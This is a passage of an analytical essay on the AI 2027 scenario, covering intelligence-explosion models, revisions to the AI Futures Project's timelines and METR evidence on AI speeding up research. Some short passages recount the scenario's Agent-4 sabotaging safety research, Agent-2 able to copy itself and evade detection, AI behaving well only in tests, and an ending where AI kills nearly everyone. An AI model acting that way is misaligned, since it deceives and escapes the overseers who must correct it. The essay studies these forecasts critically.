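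Kokotajlo and Lifland defended their higher figure by arguing that historical estimates mostly measure how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old result. These estimates miss how much more power an old algorithm would need to match a new result, which may be far more. They gave the example of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who could study for billions of years without playing as well as the best chess programs. Davidson had doubled r in earlier work to allow for such gains, but they thought this was not enough. Their argument is sound, but it doesn't show how large the correction should be, and they said the disagreement came down mainly to intuition.

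Whatever r is at the start, it must fall as software approaches the limit the hardware allows. AI 2027 illustrates this with a case in which the cost of training a given model halves every year. AI that speeds up research 100-fold would halve it every four days, but there might be only five to ten halvings before software reached a limit, so the burst would last a few weeks. Estimates of the limit differ enormously. By default, Epoch AI's GATE model caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, while Davidson's 2023 model caps it at a trillion times. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far efficiency could rise above that of the human brain. Replying to a comment on LessWrong, one of the two accepted that the resulting range was too narrow and that a wider one would make really dramatic explosions more likely.

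### Two conditions instead of one

All these calculations treat AI progress as a single quantity. Tadepalli separates efficiency from the share of tasks AI can do, and finds two conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware. The tasks complement each other, so too little work on one holds back the rest.

Efficiency must grow fast enough to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the share of tasks that AI can do must also grow fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its tasks almost instantly, but the work is then held up until people finish theirs. The company has to divide the same AI workforce among more and more tasks if only the share improves.

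People's remaining tasks set a ceiling on research even if AI labour is unlimited:

highest possible research speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

The elasticity σ measures how easily work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61, as in GATE. The ceiling on research is about six times what people would do alone if AI can do half of all tasks, and about 370 times if it can do 90%. If σ were zero, so that no task could make up for another, the ceilings would be two times and ten times.

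Each condition has its own version of r, which Tadepalli estimates from recent trends. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers at leading companies about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. At 1.07, each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep the loop going.

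The capability returns are much higher, at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. To estimate them, Tadepalli had to infer how fast AI is taking over research tasks, which nobody measures directly. METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Judging by the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. With returns of 3.45, each doubling of total research raises the ceiling about elevenfold. The calculation assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, and that AI research has the same mix of long and short tasks as METR's tests.

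Tadepalli drew the inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. In 37%, the share of tasks grew fast enough but efficiency did not, and in 7% the reverse happened. In the remaining 7%, neither condition held.

The 49% figure is the share of draws that led to an intelligence explosion. The draws came from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading the figure as the probability of an explosion, and the data are too noisy to give a precise one. The figure also depends on a central estimate very close to the threshold. If the efficiency returns were about 6% lower, the baseline case would have no explosion.

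In the sensitivity analysis, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

Tadepalli pooled four measurements of this rate. The table shows the efficiency returns that each would give alone, with the same growth in researchers.

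| What the researchers measured | Yearly gain in efficiency | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to run open models at a fixed score on hard science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power to reach a fixed performance in image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Gains in language models that don't depend on the scale of training | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

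Tadepalli considers the top row closest to the right input for the model, because it measures the cost of running AI rather than training it. But that estimate comes from a small set of models over about a year and a half. On its own, it would give a scenario writer grounds to predict an explosion, which the bottom row would not.

### The shortage of chips for experiments

The most serious objection to a software intelligence explosion is that AI research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but not the computing power they would use for experiments.

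The effect on r could be large. If research effort depends equally on people, whose number has grown 2.4-fold a year, and on computing power for experiments, which has grown fivefold a year, then effort has grown about 3.5-fold a year. The same efficiency gains then imply an r of only about 0.75 instead of 1.07. On fixed hardware, only the labour half of that effort could keep growing, which would halve r to less than 0.4. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI similarly argued that r is probably near or below 1 once experiments and data count as inputs, and that an explosion would raise efficiency less than tenfold before it ended.

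The equal split in that example assumes that labour can replace hardware to some extent. The dispute is mainly about how far it can, and the evidence doesn't settle it. Tadepalli cites estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu that range from no substitution to easy substitution. If no substitution is possible, a thousand extra researchers with no extra chips achieve nothing, whereas if substitution is easy, they can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about each experiment.

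The bottom row of the table above adds to the doubt. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language models with and without particular inventions and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 of that gain came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training. If future inventions also help mainly in larger training runs, software could improve much more slowly once hardware stops growing.

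Kokotajlo and Lifland allowed for scarce chips when they estimated that superhuman AI researchers would make research 25 times as fast. They began with a company whose staff all work 30 times as fast, which leaves each of them with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power, and the median answer was 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because leading companies depend more on large experiments. They then extrapolated to a thirtyfold cut and got 22%, although their formula gives 26%. At 22% of the normal pace per hour of thought, the company's research would go about seven times as fast.

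They multiplied the seven by three for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then reduced the result to 26 because the copies would think alike. If they had kept the poll's 60%, the final figure would have been about 55, and with the poll's lowest answer, 20%, about 11. Over that range, the gap that takes four months in the forecast would last between two and nine months.

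A survey of five current or former employees of AI companies led to nearly the same figure, 24, partly because both calculations include the same factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried a third method, multiplying separate guesses as they had for the superhuman coder. This gave 417, which they set aside because it felt too high.

Their main reply to the objection is that better researchers get more out of each experiment. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go, with the same chips, if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing better experiments. The later speed-ups in AI 2027 depend on the 3.25 figure. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far above the best human as the best is above the median,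 and 3.25 × 3.25 is about ten, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250.

This also answers a simpler form of the objection, that if AI can't speed up a task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research can never go more than ten times as fast. An AI that picks experiments twice as valuable doubles progress even if each experiment takes as long as before. The logic is right, and the high salaries of top researchers suggest that companies value this skill. But the survey covers differences between people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland had to assume that the benefits continue far beyond the human range. Tadepalli's model can't test that assumption, because it treats AI that exceeds people at a task only as more efficient AI.

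Even in the story, a shortage of chips limits the speed of research. In September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. That is nominally the work of 15 million researchers, but progress is only 50 times as fast as normal because the copies compete for computing power to run experiments.

### Faster than exponential, but not vertical

Ord raises a different problem with the growth equation, which treats improvement as continuous even though AI improves in rounds. Each system has to build or retrain the next before the gain can feed back into research. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite by a certain date.

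In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, described a case where computer speed would become infinite in a finite time. If AI took over the work of improving computers, each doubling of their speed would halve the time needed for the next. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But it isn't enough for the rounds to shrink towards zero. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on eventually add up to more than any given number of years, so growth stays finite at every date.

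If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, software efficiency can't become infinite at a finite date, however large the improvement per round. Suppose that every round takes three months and that software improves by a factor of 2 in the first, 4 in the second, 16 in the third and 256 in the fourth. After a year it is about 33,000 times as efficient. This growth is far faster than exponential, but efficiency remains finite at every date. Ord therefore expects any explosive growth to take this form by default, whereas the usual equation with r above 1 always reaches infinity at a finite date.

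Some rounds could be very short. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools around a model in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Better methods of initial training take months to pay off, and new chipmaking machinery can take decades. AI 2027 describes a plausible way to shorten the wait, in which OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day and, by June 2027, has replaced giant new training runs with almost continuous further training.

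If each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop, takeoff would have several phases. Progress starts at the exponential rate human researchers can sustain, then accelerates as AI shortens the time each generation takes. Once that time reaches its minimum, progress settles at a much faster exponential rate, provided each generation improves AI by a constant percentage. It then levels off as AI approaches some limit. A superexponential curve might fit the accelerating phase well but greatly overestimate progress in the next one.

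Ord's analysis also weakens AI 2027's argument that time horizons must eventually become infinite. A time horizon resembles the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes. An AI with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kind of task METR sets. It could still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and other systems could solve much harder problems with less computing power.

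Measurements of r over a few years can't settle whether an explosion is under way. For example, growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after is superexponential, but a quantity that keeps growing in this pattern never becomes infinite. The answer depends on how returns and generation times change over the whole course of development, most of which lies in the future. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning.

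## Did the story change when its authors' numbers changed?

On 30 December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced AI 2027's separate timelines and takeoff models with a single model that runs from the present to superintelligence on one set of assumptions. With median parameters, the new model moved the arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The scenario, published nine months earlier, kept its original dates.

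### Coding, research taste and self-improvement

The first stage of the new AI Futures Model ends with the automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which also had to be far faster than the company's best engineer. The model extends METR's time horizons until they reach the length the forecaster thinks an automated coder needs. It also allows for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

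In the second stage, AI acquires "research taste", the judgement needed to choose a direction, pick experiments and learn from them. The stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches the best human's. AI 2027 had also required this AI to be much faster and more numerous than people.

In the third stage, people no longer contribute, and AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Lifland estimated that the best researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much as the median researcher's. AI 2027 defines a superintelligent researcher as one that exceeds the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, so its experiments would be worth about 50 times (3.7³) as much as the median researcher's. This again assumes that the benefits continue far beyond the human range, and Kokotajlo trusted the model less on how fast takeoff would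 be than on when it would start.

### Where the five years came from

The AI Futures Project divided the delay into four parts.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |

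These figures start from the old model's superexponential curve. Measured from its exponential curve, the delay is three and a quarter years.

New measurements account for only about 0.6 years of the five-year change. AI's 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than the old model's median parameters implied. Even that is debatable, because the comparison leaves out the 50% level, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had done well. The other 4.4 years came from changes in how the authors modelled progress and what they assumed about the future.

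By mid-2025, critics had helped uncover some of the problems behind the two-year delay, including the missing allowance for diminishing returns and the error in the research speed-up. The correction in the last row is for a bigger omission. In the old model, software progress depended on researchers but not on the chips they used for experiments.

Even with all these changes, the new model gives a 9% chance that a superhuman coder will arrive before the old median date.

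### A takeoff that slows down

In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new median case, it would take 1.2 times as long if research taste were the only thing improving. This corresponds to a fall in r, the returns to research, to about 0.8, below the threshold for a software intelligence explosion. (The old model's r was 2.77 at one point and 1.56 at another, though the gap between a median and a top researcher alone implied about 4.)

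In AI 2027's takeoff forecast, the speed-up rises from 5 to 2,000, which is almost nine doublings. If the first doubling takes three months, nine take about ten months at the old ratio and more than five years at the new one. The speed-up rises faster in the full model because the company keeps adding chips and its AI keeps getting better at coding.

The simulations vary widely around the median. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of them, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model. The new model also gives a 38% chance that superintelligence will arrive within 13 months of the superhuman coder. That was the old median forecast, so the story's rapid takeoff had gone from a typical result to a minority one.

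Most of the difference came from a new estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. The authors based it on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. That is better evidence than a guess about how long people would need to cross each gap, but those measures may not resemble research taste.

### Adjustments by hand

The authors then adjusted the results by judgement. With Lifland's parameters, the model estimated late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved this to mid-2032, and the late end of his 80% range from 2062 to 2085, mainly because he thought the model probably contained mistakes nobody had found. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, and thought the later corrections had supported it. He also expected a shortage of training data to slow progress a little.

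Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast in the other direction. The model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out what AI could do for chip production and the wider economy. These reasons are sensible, but they don't determine how large an adjustment should be. The 18 months he added to the date are almost a third of the delay that all the remodelling had produced.

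The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition about where things were heading. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and kept the model's median of late 2029, but widened the range in both directions. When he checked the assumed curve by switching to an exponential trend in time horizons, the date moved five years, to 2034, as much as all four changes in the table combined.

But he doubted that the other parameters should stay fixed in this check. Anyone who prefers an exponential trend must mean something different by a time horizon, and so might choose a different horizon for the automated coder.

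### "Basically the same sequence of events"

Kokotajlo wrote that his intuitive sense of the next few years was still "basically the same sequence of events" as in AI 2027, perhaps taking a year or two longer. He noted minor differences, such as no longer expecting one company to have as large a lead as OpenBrain has in the scenario.

The authors' definitions fix part of that sequence, whatever the parameters. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it also qualifies as an automated coder, so research can't be automated before coding. The theft of OpenBrain's AI model, the leak to the *New York Times* and the committee's vote are not in the authors' model, so changing its parameters can't make them more or less likely.

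But the vote depends on the speed of takeoff, because the case against stopping Agent-4 is that China is only two months behind. In a five-year takeoff, a two-month lead would matter much less, and the committee would need another reason to hurry. So the plot doesn't hold up under the new median case, even if every event in it remains possible.

The authors gave reasons for not changing the story. In November 2025 they added a note to AI 2027 stressing that 2027 had been their most likely year, not their median. One of them has written that a delay of a year wouldn't have changed the implications much, and that they would have rewritten the scenario if the original timelines model had made 2027 look implausible. Lifland told AXRP that making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have been a lot of work, although the takeoff forecast did influence how they spaced the milestones.

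The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* also complains of substantial errors in several newspaper articles about the new model, including one in The Guardian with a headline about an expert delaying the possible destruction of humanity. The scenario's title also contributed to the confusion because it includes a year.

The new model gives the authors a better defense than the work of rewriting the story does. Early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same simulations, partly because some parameters increase the effect of automation both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. Among simulations in which the coder arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that speed up more sharply than in the old model, compared with 17% of all simulations. A scenario set in 2027 should therefore have a faster takeoff than the overall median.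 Even so, about two-thirds of the simulations with that date have a slower takeoff than AI 2027's model.

Kokotajlo's trust in his intuition comes partly from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario he wrote in 2021 with hardly any modelling. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the scenario's technical forecasts held up, including one that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Most of its political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts did not hold up.

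AI 2027 has had a similar record so far. In August 2026 its authors judged that the section on coding in early 2026 had been very accurate. The next section, in which China merges its AI projects and prioritizes computing power, looked like a miss. That matters for the rest of the plot because China's decision to catch up leads to the theft.

### The dates come back

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reversed much of the delay after only three months. The table shows when each author thought an automated coder would arrive, except in the first row, which is for the superhuman coder.

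| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By August, Kokotajlo expected the automated coder sooner than he had expected the superhuman coder when AI 2027 came out. In December he had thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two. The August forecasts assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention. Earlier forecasts were unclear about this, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

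The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also changed how the model finds the date. Its authors acknowledged that they didn't know what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and the coding speed-up, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. They gave the speed-up the most weight and offered a simple formula for it:

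months to wait = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (speed-up now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that AI made engineers twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The next table changes one of these values at a time, using other figures from the same update.

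| Changed value | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Speed-up now is 1.04 (low end of a METR study) | April 2030 |
| Speed-up now is 1.2 (high end of that study) | May 2029 |
| Speed-up now is 4 (survey of Anthropic staff) | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Speed-up needed is 32 (the full model's median) | September 2028 |

METR thought its study underestimated the speed-up, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimated it. The two sources give dates more than two and a half years apart. Better measurements could settle that disagreement, but not the question of what time horizon would be sufficient, which nobody can measure in advance.

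The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the parameters for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They mostly avoided looking at results while choosing the parameters, though Lifland saw some from the simple formula before he set his values for the speed-up.

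Kokotajlo also used the story as evidence for his forecast. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in AI 2027. At that pace, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. By August, Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%, which implied an automated coder in mid-2027, so he moved his forecast one month earlier.

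### One report moves everything

On 5 November 2026 METR published an investigation of AI progress inside Anthropic. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that a combined score from many benchmarks had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). It also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

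In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). They put this five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the estimated effect of AI on software research had lagged far behind the scenario's other measures.

The result was also unlikely under the August version of their own model, which gave less than a 4% chance of so large an acceleration by November even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive in the group. All the forecasters now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

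They reached these forecasts after comparing several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of the extra research speed-up per benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
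| Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The first method gives the earliest date and deserves the least trust. It discards more than 96% of the runs with Kokotajlo's parameters and relies on the unusual ones that remain. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, the date moved later. They investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. The simpler methods are more persuasive, because four different extrapolations all gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

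In December 2025 almost all of the change came from remodelling, but this time a single report had the largest influence. The new figure is also sensitive to assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions. 凤凰网 reports that under other assumptions METR got an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, it makes progress between 1.08 and 2.5 times as fast. At the lower end, there would be little reason to change the forecast.

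Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings and then reconsidered. METR had concluded that growth in training compute could not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments probably explains some of it. Tadepalli also points out that the report covers only the automation of AI research, not whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts in every field. People who expect slow progress often argue that AI would first have to collect data from those fields.

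Data from other companies suggest that AI is less capable in practice than the benchmarks imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares AI 2027's 80% time horizons with figures for real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the scenario's horizons are 111 and 114 times as long. Lifland had allowed for a 20-fold gap, requiring a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks to represent six months of real work. The gaps Naam finds are more than five times as large.

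The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warned that small changes in acceleration can change the date dramatically. The forecasts of the previous eleven months support this. Even before METR's report, Kokotajlo had moved his date for the automated coder earlier by two years.

### The next scenario

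The AI Futures Project did use later dates in another story, *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. The story is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments together delay it until 2040. World output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or 70% a year, even with severe limits on AI and robots. By comparison, Kahn and his colleagues had allowed two centuries for twenty- or thirtyfold growth.

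The 2030 date was consistent with the April 2026 forecasts, when Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028. The new plot also led to a change in the model. To work out how limits on computing power would affect progress, the authors began to simulate the leading company's training runs explicitly. As Ord had argued, better software helps only once a company has trained a system that uses it, and adding this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. The AI Futures Project included the change in its August forecasts.

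*AI 2040* depends on its dates more than *AI 2027* does, because governments need time to act before superintelligence arrives. It includes a presidential campaign in which both candidates propose increasingly dramatic measures on AI. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will come before the 2028 election. In November, Lifland and colleagues still recommended the kind of international agreement the scenario describes, but they now wanted the whole industry to pause first.

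## Can the same figures support a different story?

AI 2027 has two opposite endings that share every figure until the committee votes in October 2027, so one set of numbers supports both stories. How much more of the plot another writer could change depends on which events follow from the numbers.

### Where the events come from

AI 2027 draws on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and experience at OpenAI. The table sorts twelve of its events by their main basis. "Modelled" means that a forecast supplies the event's date or size, "argued" means that the event rests on written reasons, and "chosen" means that it was picked from several plausible courses.

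| Event | Date in the story | Basis | Source of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain builds data centres that can train a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute | late 2025 | Modelled | Compute forecast |
| AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster | early 2026 | Modelled | Estimates of the research speed-up |
| China merges its AI research | mid-2026 | Chosen | A shortage of chips gives China a motive |
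| The stock market gains 30% in a year and 10,000 people protest against AI | late 2026 | Chosen | No supplement covers either |
| China steals Agent-2 | February 2027 | Argued | Security supplement |
| The President decides not to nationalise OpenBrain | February 2027 | Chosen | His advisers oppose it |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Modelled | Timelines forecast, although the authors picked the year first |
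| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | Modelled | Takeoff forecast |
| Agent-4 shows signs of sabotaging safety research | September 2027 | Argued | Supplement on the AI's goals |
| A committee votes on Agent-4 | October 2027 | Chosen | The authors wrote both outcomes |
| Superintelligence, if OpenBrain races on | December 2027 | Modelled | Takeoff forecast |
| The AI kills nearly everyone, in one ending | 2030 | Argued | The AI's goals and its power |

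All five modelled events happen inside OpenBrain. The parts of the story that involve another government, the public or the AI's motives depend on argument or choice.

China's motive for the theft is based on modelling, and its opportunity is based on argument. The motive is a shortage of computing power, since even China's merged national project has only about 6% of the world's total. Stealing Agent-1 would make Chinese research nearly 50% faster, but Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress, so China gains by waiting to steal Agent-2.

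OpenBrain has reached the third of RAND's five levels of computer security, which should stop criminal gangs, but keeping out a determined state requires the fourth or fifth. That is a good argument that China could steal the model. AI 2027 is guessing that China's leaders would try and that they would succeed in February 2027.

The argument about the AI's goals starts from the fact that, with current training methods, developers can't check whether an AI has adopted the goals they trained it to have or merely behaves well in tests. In the scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 could copy itself onto other computers and evade detection, but the team doesn't know whether it would try to. Faster research leaves less time to find out, which makes a bad outcome more plausible. But neither the timelines forecast nor the takeoff forecast includes a probability that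 the AI turns against people.

The political choices are the easiest to change. In February 2027, a staff memo offers the President options from business as usual to full nationalisation. A different President could nationalise OpenBrain that month without contradicting any of the forecasts.

AI 2027 says its forecasts through the end of 2026 are much better grounded than its later ones, because they extrapolate straight lines for compute, algorithms and benchmark scores. This is true only of the events that were modelled. The scenario also has China merging its AI research in 2026, but no trend line led to that forecast, and by August 2026 it looked wrong.

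### Slower stories from much the same data

The Meadows team and the Hudson Institute used similar figures for growth up to 2000, but the Meadows team then described collapse, while the Hudson Institute described lasting wealth. Critics of AI 2027 likewise accept much of its evidence about AI's progress but expect future progress to be slower than it describes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give one such account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improvements in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products. In their view, adoption takes decades because organisations have to change their work, rules and responsibilities. They compare AI with electricity, which did little for factories until owners redesigned them around it.

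AI 2027's timelines and takeoff models leave out the delay between AI becoming able to do work and organisations letting it do that work. Suppose that in 2027 organisations use AI for 1% of the work it could take over, and that adoption then follows an S-shaped curve. If going from 10% to 90% takes five years, AI does 12% of that work in 2030 and 92% in 2035. If it takes thirty years, the shares are under 2% and about 3%. AI's abilities are the same in both cases, so measurements of time horizons or training compute could not distinguish them.

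This delay matters less inside an AI company, which can use its own systems as soon as they work. The events modelled in AI 2027 could therefore all happen before most offices had chosen which AI systems to buy. To rule those events out, Narayanan and Kapoor also need their argument that some knowledge comes only from slow experience in the real world. That argument corresponds to a parameter in Tadepalli's model, the share of research tasks that only people can do. If that share stayed at 10%, it could cap research at ten times its normal pace. In AI 2027, OpenBrain reaches that pace in June 2027, before the superhuman AI researcher, the sabotage and the vote.

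In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept more of the case for rapid progress. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. They still think human and organisational change will determine how fast AI's effects arrive, and they don't assume that automated research will lead to superintelligence. Their disagreement with AI 2027 is therefore narrower, and mostly concerns events after August 2027 in the story.

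In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation. His view differs from AI 2027 on one parameter, which is how far extra AI researchers can make up for a shortage of data and of chips for experiments. Erdil and Barnett set a tenfold gain in efficiency as an upper limit on an intelligence explosion, which equals about ten months of progress at the recent pace. An explosion of that size could therefore happen in 2027 and full automation could still be more than a decade away.

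Part of the gap between 2027 and 2040 comes from differing definitions, because full automation covers far more work than coding and AI research. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Even with one definition, rewording the question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

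Definitions don't explain every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe such a split over AI's growing role in research. Some observers see this growth as a sign that fully automated research is on the way, while others see it as a routine extension of existing software tools.

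### What the measurements of 2026 exclude

Faster progress can come from AI's help with research or from a one-time change in how companies train it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures of ability and found an acceleration at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Several things changed within a few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer. One of the four measures, from a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, which would make the acceleration real but uneven.

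METR's November 2026 finding is harder to explain that way. METR calculated from OpenAI's data that pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text before any training in reasoning or tool use.

People who expect a fast takeoff can point out that AI-assisted research should look like this, since the improvement appears in the basic model and not just in the tasks that companies train for. A sceptic can reply that the data come from one company and cover less than a year, and that a single better training method could produce the same drop. METR's result counts strongly against the idea that reasoning models explain all the recent acceleration. The cause is still unsettled, and the fast-takeoff account holds only if that cause is a feedback loop that continues.

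Evidence from Google DeepMind seems mixed on whether AI is speeding up its own development. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant speed-up in its AI progress and attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that on 29 November the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities.

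Both statements can be true. The October finding is about the pace of progress, while Kavukcuoglu was describing one cause of that pace. If progress would have slowed by a third without AI's help because ideas are getting harder to find, a 1.5-fold speed-up from AI would keep the pace steady.

Kavukcuoglu also credited AI with the lab's faster release schedule. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. But these were variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the number of releases is weak evidence about the pace of research. Faisal adds that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the loop runs on its own. The cautious reading is supported by FutureSearch's report that Google DeepMind lists its thresholds for automating and for accelerating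 AI research as not reached by Argon. FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that the company will report crossing one by the end of 2027.

In AI 2027, the latest version of Agent-1 can double the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027, which makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues' estimate for Anthropic is higher, at 1.7, and Google DeepMind's steady pace is lower. But the scenario depends on only one company speeding up, so Google DeepMind's result doesn't contradict it.

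The measurements rule out some stories. AI progress hasn't stalled, since the steady pace that Google DeepMind reported is still growth. AI also hadn't doubled the pace of progress at every leading company by late 2026. But the figures are consistent with both AI 2027 and scenarios with slower progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's main claim is about adoption outside AI companies, which none of these figures measures. Erdil's main claim depends on what happens when research labour grows much faster than chips, but companies have so far kept adding both.

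### An 18-month takeoff in policy models

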